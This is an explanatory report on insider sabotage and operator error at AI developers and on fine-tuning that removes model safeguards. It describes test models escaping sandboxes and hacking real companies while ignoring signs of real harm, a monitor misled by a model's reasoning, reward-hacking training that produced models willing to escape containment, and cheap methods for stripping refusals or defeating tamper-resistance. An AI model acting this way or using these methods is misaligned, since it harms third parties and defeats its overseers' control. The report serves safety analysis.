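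They also explain why it took them so long to suspect a person. When a few machines out of many malfunction only some of the time, the cause may be faulty hardware, bad data, a poor setting or a mistake in the code. The Goku team spent May to July reading logs, rerunning jobs and trying to reproduce the faults on other machines. When a run recovered after a fix, nobody could be sure the fix was the reason. According to the document, Tian took part in the debugging discussions throughout. If so, the person causing the faults could also influence where others looked for them.

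On 30 July, a team member examining a failed run happened to find that someone had altered part of PyTorch, a standard software library for building AI models, on one machine. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had logged in. The next day the team found files in his personal directory that they believe he had written to disrupt training.

The change was in PyTorch, which comes from outside the company and which engineers rarely reread, so a reviewer who approved every line of the team's own code would have seen nothing wrong. A check that the approved code is what ran would also have to cover the installed libraries. The login record led to a suspect, but only after somebody had found the change by chance and thought to look at the logins.

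In the same document, Tian's former colleagues also make allegations about a separate image-generation project he led. They allege that the model he let teammates try was PixArt, an existing open-source model, and that the project's own model performed far worse than what he had shown. They also allege that he had the system add the word "City" to every request so that a colleague who gave PixArt the same request would not get a matching picture. If this is true, it is a small version of the model swap that Banerjee and Aarne warn about, and comparing the hashes of the demonstration model and the project's saved weights would have exposed it. No court has tested these allegations, and neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to them when 凤凰网科技 published its report.

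Tian admits only that he stopped or stalled a colleague's programs several times. The four months, the damage to Goku and the substituted model remain allegations.

### Eighty-nine terabytes in Beijing

Courts have fully decided only one of the four cases. In August 2026 China's top prosecuting body released details of what it called Beijing's first criminal case of sabotaging an AI model. *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), from the Hong Kong outlet 星岛头条, reports the case at length. The defendant, an engineer surnamed Wang, worked on AI-generated short dramas at a technology company. In the summer of 2024 his department told staff three times to move their files to a new group of servers, and warned that the department would then lose the right to use the old ones. Wang acknowledged the messages.

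On 3 September he logged in to the old servers anyway, with his old account and password, which still worked. He found nothing left in his own department's folder and tried to list the files of the AI games department, which shared the machines. When the system was slow to respond, he used top-level administrator rights to force the deletion of everything in that directory, and went home. Maintenance staff noticed and stopped the deletion 17 hours later. By then the company had lost 89 terabytes of data, including years of training material and models it had developed for producing 3D objects and rendering images. Its training system stopped working, and staff had to stop their research to repair the data.

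Wang said he had thought the files were no longer needed. Investigators found that he had promised to let an acquaintance in the industry use his employer's computing power, and concluded that he deleted the files to make room for the acquaintance's model. More than a month after the deletion, he wrote to the acquaintance that he would dare to do it again. A court convicted him of sabotaging a computer information system, according to IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026). The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan in compensation. A higher court dismissed his appeal.

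Deletion counts as a loss of integrity, but by the prosecutors' account Wang deleted other people's models to free up computing power he wanted to borrow, not to make anyone's model worse. His case also resembles the familiar one of a departing employee whose account stays open. He still worked for the company, but he was no longer entitled to use those servers, and his employer had announced that his access was over without actually revoking it.

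### Skill, approval and discovery

| Case | Skill needed | Second person's approval | Who noticed | Standing of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Writing one sentence | The employee asked nobody | Users who read the prompt | xAI's account |
| Grok, May 2025 | Writing an instruction | The employee bypassed the review | Users who saw the answers, within hours | xAI's account |
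| ByteDance, 2024 | Disputed: a program written by GPT, or changes to several parts of the training software | No sign that anyone had to approve | Colleagues, by chance | Partly admitted; breach of contract found, appeal pending; the rest alleged |
| Beijing, September 2024 | Typing one command | No sign that anyone had to approve | Maintenance staff, after 17 hours | Proved in court and upheld on appeal |

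Little of this took expertise. The Grok edits needed only plain English, and any system administrator knows the command Wang used. Disrupting a training run so that it looks like a hardware fault, as Tian's former colleagues describe, would take a good understanding of how training works. Tian's own version needed less, because he had an AI model write the program in 2024.

A second reader would probably have questioned that sentence and stopped the February edit. The alleged changes at ByteDance didn't go through any channel where a colleague would have seen them, so an approval rule for the team's code would not have helped unless the machines themselves blocked unapproved software.

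Members of the public noticed both changes to a public product, and staff found the two inside company systems, which users could not see. In all four cases, the effects were obvious or anyone could read the altered text. None of the reports credits a hash check, a data screen or a backdoor scanner with the discovery.

The consequences were also uneven, so a prospective saboteur could draw quite different lessons from the two cases. Wang went to prison, while Tian has since raised nearly $30 million for an AI company that investors value at $200 million. Tian told the podcast's host that the attention had been good for business.

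### How much can four cases show?

This section describes four cases, and there may well be others on the public record. The larger gap is in what companies disclose. None of the three companies was the first to tell the public. xAI explained itself after users had found the changes. ByteDance confirmed the incident about eleven weeks after the team found the suspicious files, when the story was already circulating. The Beijing company went to the police after seven weeks, but almost two years passed before prosecutors publicised the case, and the reports still don't name the company.

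Companies fear that disclosing insider incidents will damage their reputations, and most jurisdictions don't require them to report what insiders do. A laboratory that dismissed someone for tampering with a dataset and then restored a clean copy would have little reason to announce it. The public cases are therefore mostly ones that a company could not keep quiet or that ended up in court.

Some of the rarity is probably real, though. A company can't hide a chatbot that answers a question about baseball by talking about South African politics, and millions of users would notice an episode like Grok's within hours. Many people work on the widely used chatbots, so if employees often wanted to vandalise them, there should be more such episodes than there are. Theft also offers an insider a clearer reward than sabotage. Stolen trade secrets can help someone start a company or get a job at one,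 while a planted backdoor is useful only to someone with a plan for using it.

That reassurance applies only to conspicuous changes. If insiders had made fifty careful alterations to models around the world, and each had a 1% chance of ever becoming public, there would be about a 60% chance that the public had heard of none of them. These numbers are only illustrative, but 1% is not absurd, given how poorly current tests find a hidden loyalty when the tester doesn't know whom it serves. The absence of a known case is therefore weak evidence against careful tampering, and it will stay weak until companies routinely look for such changes and report what they find.

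## How do careless operators undo protections without meaning to?

Operators can accidentally alter a model or remove its safeguards, and developers have published fuller accounts of these errors than of deliberate tampering. Some of the errors changed what a model learned, while others left the model unchanged but opened up the environment meant to contain it.

### Slips, mistaken beliefs and shortcuts

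In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason sorted unsafe acts by what the person intended. In a slip, someone has a sound plan but carries it out wrongly, for instance by typing a minus sign instead of a plus. In a mistake, the person does what they meant to do, but the plan rests on a false belief or poor judgement. In a violation, the person knowingly departs from a rule or safe practice, usually to save time and without meaning any harm.

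CISA's distinction between negligence and accidents roughly separates violations from slips and mistaken beliefs, but it groups the last two together even though they need different remedies. A tool that rejects wrong inputs can stop many slips, but it can't stop an operator who enters a valid setting because of a false belief. A colleague who shares the belief will approve the setting, so somebody has to check the belief against how the system actually behaves. Neither remedy does much about violations, because the person taking the shortcut already knows the safer way but lacks the time or incentive to use it.

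Each of these has happened at AI developers. A reversed sign in OpenAI's code in 2019 was a slip. In 2026, testers acted on the mistaken belief that their models had no internet access. OpenAI employees reportedly took a shortcut by changing test tools without checking them for security problems, though it isn't clear that they broke any rule.

### A reversed sign and some old instructions

In 2019 OpenAI researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people would rate highly. Ziegler and colleagues described the work in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Because a model that chases ratings alone can end up writing gibberish, the researchers also penalised it for drifting too far from ordinary text. Training was meant to maximise, roughly,

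score − β × drift,

where β sets the weight of the penalty. While someone was reorganising the code, a bug crept in that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would probably have produced nonsense, which is easy to spot. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the two reversals together left the penalty working as intended. The model was now maximising

−score − β × drift.

The model learned to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. Raters had instructions to give very low marks to sexually explicit writing, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and found out after it had finished.

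Screening the data would not have caught this bug, because the examples and the ratings were fine. The raters were reading the model's output, so they were in the best position to notice the problem, but they had no way to stop the run. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving them something like the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota assembly line halt production.

The Grok failure of July 2025 began with an update to the software around the model. On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. In its apology, xAI said that the update had made Grok use outdated code for 16 hours, and that the underlying language model was not at fault. The old code contained instructions to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to be afraid of offending people. When the posts were extremist, so were the replies. (Nobody had retrained the model, although ordinary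 fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken a model's refusals.)

xAI's explanation doesn't settle what kind of error this was. If an engineer revived the old instructions by accident, it was a slip, but if someone read them and thought they were harmless, it was a mistake. The second possibility is quite plausible, since a request to match a user's tone looks innocent on the page. xAI had promised extra checks on prompt changes less than two months earlier. A second reader might well have approved these lines, whereas a trial run on a few hundred hostile posts would probably have exposed the problem.

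### Graders that could read the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it for signs of planned misbehavior. They try to keep it away from the graders used in reinforcement learning, because a model penalized for incriminating thoughts may learn to stop writing them down, and developers would then lose a way to supervise it.

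Both Anthropic and OpenAI have accidentally given scoring code access to a model's reasoning during training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error did this in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer's graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic said it was uncertain how much the error had changed the final model's reasoning.

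This had happened before. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, describes a separate fault in the training of Opus 4.6 that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end. An older model, Opus 4, also had its reasoning exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid it, which looks more like muddled priorities than a technical fault.

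The critique also congratulated OpenAI on seemingly avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built a system to detect this kind of exposure, scanned its past training runs and found that it had made the same error. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which assesses OpenAI's disclosure, reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (recorded attempts at a task) for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Before OpenAI built the detector, well-informed outsiders had missed the error, and evidently so had its own staff.

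OpenAI argued that the damage was probably small. Its graders gave similar rewards whether or not they could see the reasoning, and a general measure of how well the reasoning revealed a model's behaviour stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. The reviewer at Redwood mostly agreed, and said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure had caused him. He saw perhaps a 3% chance that training had taught the models to leave out worrying thoughts, such as a wish for power.

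His remaining doubt is about rare events. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in one in a thousand of the affected trajectories, and the grader marked down only those. That would be about 15 trajectories in every million (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times as high, apparently an arithmetic error). The model might learn not to mention the subject, while the average reward and the general measure barely changed. OpenAI's tests therefore rule out a large effect, but not a small one on the thoughts a supervisor most wants to read.

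Anthropic's error should have been easier to find than OpenAI's. Redwood suggests that someone could have read 100 random samples of what the scoring code received. Because the error affected 8% of episodes, that reader would have had a more than 99.9% chance of seeing at least one exposed chain of thought. For the earlier fault, which affected under 0.01% of episodes, the chance would have been below 1%. Redwood estimates that it would have taken a few person-hours to notice the larger error and a couple of person-weeks to set up a process that would usually prevent it, though it admits it is speculating about Anthropic's internal arrangements. The reader would also have needed to be told what to look for.

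Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the exposure to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its training environments, which are the tasks and scoring rules a model practises on. Staff had been producing new environments faster than the company could vet them. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month, rebuilt the software and required every repaired environment to pass review again. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from broken tasks to scoring rules a model could cheat.

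Automatic monitors had caught some of the faulty environments earlier, but human reviewers mistook the warnings for false alarms and dismissed them. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

An Anthropic experiment suggests that a careless scoring rule can change a model's behavior far from the task the rule was written for. The company deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments in which earlier models had cheated or could have. In simulated tests, the model was then willing to break out of its container, attack outside systems and tamper with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. An ordinary training run would contain a much smaller share of bad environments, so the experiment shows that the effect is possible, but not how large it usually is.

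### Tests with an open connection

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models under test had broken into real companies' systems. All three had used environments built by Irregular, a company that assesses whether new models could carry out cyberattacks. In these exercises, the model has to find information hidden on another machine in a simulated network. Developers leave off the public version's filters to measure everything the model can do, so the test is safe only if the environment is closed.

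According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could search. In one exercise, the made-up company that the model was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers normally check invented names against real ones, but had missed this little-known site.

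Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about it. Either company could have tested the connection beforehand, watched the logs during the tests or read the transcripts more thoroughly. Neither company's account identifies a person or team responsible for confirming that the connection was closed. Irregular notes that some of its tests need internet access to be realistic, so an engineer who saw an open connection could have assumed it was intentional. Having two companies involved adds little protection if each relies on the other's description of the environment without checking it.

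Irregular says the fault came from a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios. One faulty scenario could be a single engineer's oversight, but three would suggest that nobody was routinely checking connections.

| Developer | Model and time of the test | How the error came to light | Conduct after reaching real systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four Claude models, from January 2026 | Anthropic's own reviews in July and August | Mixed: one model stopped when it realised the target was real, others carried on |
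| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1, no date given | Press report, then Meta's confirmation in August | Broke into another company and reportedly altered its systems |
| Google | An unnamed Gemini model, May 2026 | Irregular told developers in late July; public in September | Stopped in all three cases, according to Google |

The error lasted for months. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped a test, which prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Within two days of starting, Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In a later assessment, Anthropic says its first search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. The company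 then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

Meta's model got out in the same way. *Meta discloses another AI model that went rogue* (Tilo, 2026) quotes Irregular as calling it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular informed developers in late July, but Google confirmed its case only after the Wall Street Journal wrote about it in September. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google had not thought the incidents worth announcing because they did no harm to the companies involved.

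The break-ins were rare, which helps explain why nobody saw them. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's first search found them in six of 141,006 runs. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing one, and Anthropic says it generally reviewed just a sample after the fact. Finding the break-ins meant searching a very large number of records in which simulated attacks were normal. But the open connection was there whether or not a model misused it, and an operator could have found it in minutes by trying to reach an outside address before the test began.

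Time pressure probably didn't help. Irregular says that developers typically expect results in 48 to 72 hours, from thousands of simulations across several models.

Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models and wrote new rules for the partners who run them. By default the test environment must have no internet access, and the partner must verify this before every evaluation. Partners must also confirm that the task has a solution, since a model that can't reach its intended target may try other targets. They must monitor each run live and end it if the model leaves the permitted area. Anthropic also wants prompts to give instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of saying that there is no internet, because an instruction still applies if someone has set up the network wrongly.

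Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and says it will recheck invented names before each run, because people register new websites all the time. It also plans to document each test's setup with its customers. Google says it worked with Irregular to change its testing process. These are the companies' own descriptions, and outsiders can't yet tell how well the new checks work.

### The operator's error and the model's conduct

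An open connection doesn't by itself cause a model to attack anyone. According to Irregular, the models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened without the operators' error, but the models also had to do something harmful.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the fit between a model's conduct and its developer's intentions). The models had said in their reasoning that the systems they found were simulated, and Anthropic believed them. As it investigated further, Anthropic withdrew that judgement. It now thinks the models were biased towards believing in a simulation despite considerable evidence against it, and were willing to risk harm to finish the task.

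Some of the evidence comes from re-running the models from midway through the original transcripts. In the case that worries Anthropic most, investigators edited Claude Mythos 5's transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed the exercise included it. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

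The operators' error explains more of the harm in the Opus 4.7 case than in the Mythos 5 case. A clear statement of scope might well have stopped Opus 4.7, but it would have been a weaker safeguard against Mythos 5, which kept finding reasons to continue. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models took such action only after saying that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right.

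Google did not regard its own incidents as misalignment, because Gemini stopped each time it realised it had entered a real service. One of Anthropic's models had stopped in much the same way. But when investigators re-ran that model from earlier points, it continued the attack in most of the re-runs, and they concluded that it may have stopped by luck. Gemini's three stops are encouraging, but Google would need to re-run it in the same way to show that it stops reliably.

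A model's mistaken assumption can also mislead the software that supervises it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated and the harm as not real. Another monitor, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. A monitor is safer if it checks facts about the network directly instead of relying on the model it is watching.

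OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026 was only partly a case of operator error. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes the models as guardrail-free versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately lowered their safeguards and asked them to pursue advanced attacks. But the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in another vendor's software, not through a connection someone had left open. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get information that would help them in the test.

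The environment would therefore have passed a check that it was set up as planned. OpenAI was still responsible for combining highly capable models, reduced safeguards and a container that might have undiscovered flaws. It could have watched the models more closely to cut short any escape it couldn't prevent.

Carefully configured tests can also go wrong. In a separate incident disclosed in August, the UK AI Security Institute intentionally gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took unauthorised actions. No misconfiguration was involved, and the failure lay more with the model's conduct and the limits the testers had set on it.

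### Warnings and unreviewed tools at OpenAI

Some people at OpenAI had seen trouble coming. Months before the Hugging Face incident, two employees emailed executives to say that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to a New York Times article carried by DT Next. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that the company added no security measures in response. They spoke anonymously, but the newspaper saw the messages. (It is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article acknowledges.)

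Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He said it kept improving its practices but recognised "a need to move faster". He also said it had slowed some AI development while it strengthened security in research and testing. In his reported comments, he didn't dispute that the emails were sent or explain why executives didn't act on them.

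A Reuters report in The Indian Express describes a more routine kind of carelessness. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes (isolated environments) where researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and nobody consistently tested the changes for security problems. OpenAI told Reuters that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One source said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

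Each change was probably sensible by itself. A researcher who needs a sandbox to do something new can change it in an afternoon, while a security review might take longer than the experiment. After many such changes, nobody can be sure that the sandbox still isolates what is inside it. These shortcuts are hard to discourage because nearly all of them turn out fine.

Neither article shows that an ignored warning or an unreviewed change caused the Hugging Face escape. The models used a flaw in a vendor's product, and nobody has said publicly that an employee's change exposed it. The warning about monitoring is more relevant, since closer monitoring could have limited the damage even if the flaw remained.

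Few outside rules would have required OpenAI to act differently. California's SB 53, the only state law on advanced AI safety in force that summer, requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. According to Transformer, the law sets no minimum standard for managing those risks.

### When "human error" explains something

Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, wrote that the details of Google's case "point to human error". This is true but incomplete. An engineer overlooked an obscure but real website, which helps explain why one particular company became a target. It doesn't explain why that oversight was enough to expose a real company to attack.

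That also required an open connection, filters that had been deliberately turned off, a prompt that set no boundaries, and nobody watching closely enough to intervene. Anthropic later admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. Because developers run these tests many thousands of times, a slip or mistaken belief was likely to defeat that layer eventually.

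In his later work on accidents in organisations, Reason recommends a substitution test, which he credits to Neil Johnston. An investigator imagines replacing the person who erred with someone equally qualified, and asks whether the outcome would probably have been the same. If it would, blaming that person explains very little. The 2026 incidents are close to a real-life version of this test, because staff at three developers used Irregular's environments and none of them reported the open connection before late July. Replacing one engineer at one company would probably not have helped. The exposure of reasoning to graders looks similar, since Anthropic repeated the error and OpenAI made it separately.

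The label "careless" fits some cases. Suppose ten reviewers handle the same kind of warnings from Anthropic's monitors, and one dismisses valid warnings five times as often as the rest. Because the process works for the others, that reviewer's judgement is a cause of the problem, and training or a different job might fix it. If all ten dismiss valid warnings at about the same rate, the company should look at the monitor, the workload and the criteria it gave them.

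Anthropic says it follows a "blameless" approach to reviewing incidents, in which staff look for what to repair rather than whom to punish. This is sensible for slips and mistaken beliefs, because people who fear punishment may hide them. It suits the reported events at OpenAI less well. If the employees' account is accurate, executives knew the monitoring was weak and chose to go ahead. Blaming human error would shift attention to whoever was running the test that day, while blaming the system would hide that particular people had decided how it should work. Recording who received each warning and who decided to proceed at least makes it possible to tell a decision from an accident.

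## Can a model itself resist the people who hold its weights?

The checks described so far depend on people, who can skip or disable them. A more ambitious approach is to build the protection into the model, so that even someone who holds the weights cannot remove it.

Holding the weights is the strongest form of privileged access. An ordinary user can only type requests. A customer may also fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples, but if the developer runs that training, it can inspect the examples and test the result. Someone with a copy of the weights can train the model on anything, as often as they like, and then run it without filters or monitoring. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which deals with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, points out that neither access rules nor outside filters can constrain a person who runs their own copy. Most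 research on the problem concerns strangers who download such models, but an engineer who can copy a laboratory's unreleased weights can do the same things with them, perhaps on better hardware.

Refusals offer little protection here because they come from training, and further training can remove them. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The share of prohibited requests they tried that produced an answer with the most harmful grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8%.

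### Losing refusals by accident

The same study found a problem for customers who don't want to remove a model's safeguards. The researchers fine-tuned two models on harmless public data: Alpaca and Dolly, which pair everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which covers questions about images. They then gave each model 330 prohibited requests, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows how often answers got a 5, the most harmful grade.

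| Model | Harmless data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

In the first row, the number of harmful answers rose from about 18 to about 105. Deliberate attacks did far more damage, but here nobody had done anything wrong. The Llama-2 runs used the officially recommended settings, and screening the data would have found nothing to remove. A school that fine-tuned a model as a tutor could end up with one that helps pupils do things the original would have refused. The school might not notice, because the tutoring would still work.

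Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may forget its earlier safety training when it learns something new, or that helpful examples teach it to put helpfulness ahead of caution. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects later explanations. One is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and a small part of the weights, so a modest change can disturb it. Another is that the much larger body of pre-training data pulls the model back towards how it behaved before safety training. All of these explanations may be partly right.

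The choice of fine-tuning examples also affects how much safety a model loses. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers chose harmless examples that the model represented internally in much the same way as harmful ones, and found that fine-tuning on them weakened safety. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) used a similar method on three audio models. The success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals, rose from single digits to as much as 87.12%. An ordinary customer should expect less damage, since the researchers chose data for its similarity to harmful material. A malicious customer could choose data the same way to get past a screen for harmful examples.

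Newer models still have this weakness. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used *TamperBench*, a standard set of tampering tests, and found that fine-tuning on harmless data still made open-weight models more harmful, with little loss of ability. They searched for the training settings that did the most damage, so their scores are closer to a worst case than to what a typical customer would see.

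Adding refusals to the training data helps somewhat. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 safety examples into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning, and 1,000 examples did no better. A customer should therefore repeat the safety tests after every round of fine-tuning, however innocent the data looks. The tests need to cover many kinds of request because the damage was uneven, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the more vulnerable categories. Such tests are better at finding accidental damage than sabotage. When the researchers planted a backdoor, the model's harmful response rate was 4.2% on the ordinary test but 63.3% when the trigger was present.

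### Training against simulated tampering

Several groups have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks. The developer first scrambles the model's internal handling of a dangerous subject. A simulated attacker then fine-tunes a copy for 64 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, to bring the knowledge back. The developer measures how far the attacker got and changes the original weights so that the same attack would work less well. This cycle repeats 750 times.

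In simplified form, the training looks for weights θ that minimise

a × R(attack(θ)) + b × D(θ).

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after the simulated fine-tuning. R is a penalty that falls as the attacked model becomes less certain about text on the dangerous subject. D is a penalty for losing ordinary abilities. The coefficients a and b set the balance between R and D (4 and 1 in the biosecurity experiments). Without D, the method could succeed by filling the weights with noise, which would make the model useless to everyone.

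The choice of R made a large difference. An earlier approach tried to maximize the attacker's training error, but the model learned to make the error spike in the first few steps, and the attacker then recovered. When the researchers rewarded uncertainty instead, the simulated attacker made little progress at any stage.

TAR's developers tested it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge about weapons. Guessing would score 25%. On biosecurity, the undefended model scored 70.5% and the TAR model 28.1%. After 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, the TAR model's average rose only to 35.2%, compared with 61.3% for the best rival method. But the TAR model scored lower on other subjects, at 54.7% compared with 67.3% for the undefended model. TAR also did much less to preserve refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared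 with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

Tamirisa and colleagues excluded attackers who would use a significant fraction of the computing needed to train the model from scratch, since they could build their own model without safeguards. This limit is sensible when the attacker is a stranger with a downloaded copy, but less reassuring when the attacker works at the laboratory and may have access to the machines that trained the model.

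### What repeated attacks revealed

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined TAR and another defence called RepNoise. They first reran each attack five times with the original code and settings but different random choices. Tamirisa's team had reported that two of three attacks on TAR failed completely and the third reached about 45%. In the reruns, the best attempt at each attack exceeded 60%. The original RepNoise tests had involved no randomness. When the researchers shuffled the training data, the best of five attempts at some settings made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

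The published figures fell within the range of the reruns, so they weren't false. But a single result is weak evidence of what an attacker can achieve by trying again. If an attack works one time in four, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once, and can keep the best model.

Small changes to the training settings made the attacks on TAR more reliable. Some of TAR's protection seemed to come from the attacker's training becoming unstable in the first few steps, and a steadier schedule avoided this. TAR's designers had chosen their penalty to try to eliminate a similar weakness.

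One version of TAR failed without any retraining. When Qi and colleagues put the test questions in the model's usual chat format, its score rose from chance to more than 45%. Tamirisa's team released a corrected version after finding biology text in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities. The new version no longer had this weakness, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model. It also complied more often with other kinds of harmful requests, so adding the safeguard had apparently weakened an existing one.

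The TAR paper originally claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, according to Qi and colleagues, but its revised text claims hundreds. Qi and colleagues would like developers to make limited claims, as makers of safes do. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for a model would specify which kinds of tampering its safeguards resist and for how long.

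In a broader test, Hossain and colleagues later subjected 21 open-weight models, five of them with special defences, to nine kinds of tampering, searching through 40 combinations of settings for each. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 under the worst attack. When they applied TAR themselves, it lowered the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on two others. Most of the tests used models with at most 8 billion parameters, but smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

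Some defences did better against weaker tampering, with no more than 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. Booster might therefore help a customer whose data contains a few harmful examples, but it would not stop an insider who can keep training the model.

Someone running their own copy of a model may not need to retrain it to get around its safeguards. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that they can instead manipulate the model's prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources. A safeguard could pass every fine-tuning test and still fail against these methods.

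### Leaving the knowledge out

Fine-tuning can recover knowledge that a safeguard has only hidden. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning it at all. They used a list of keywords to find documents about potentially dangerous biology, and in one version a small AI classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered data.

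The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects but knew much less of the biology in question. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards added after pre-training had withstood.

Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the knowledge that the developer had left out. The same fine-tuning quickly disabled a rival safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous topics. For a careless customer, the failure to restore knowledge is the most encouraging of these results, because harmless data is unlikely to contain what the developer left out.

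A determined attacker could still afford 10,000 steps. The attacks took about 17 hours on two advanced processors, and a forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates the cost at about $200. The post adds that the largest models have trillions of parameters and that nobody knows how many steps it would take to undo their safeguards.

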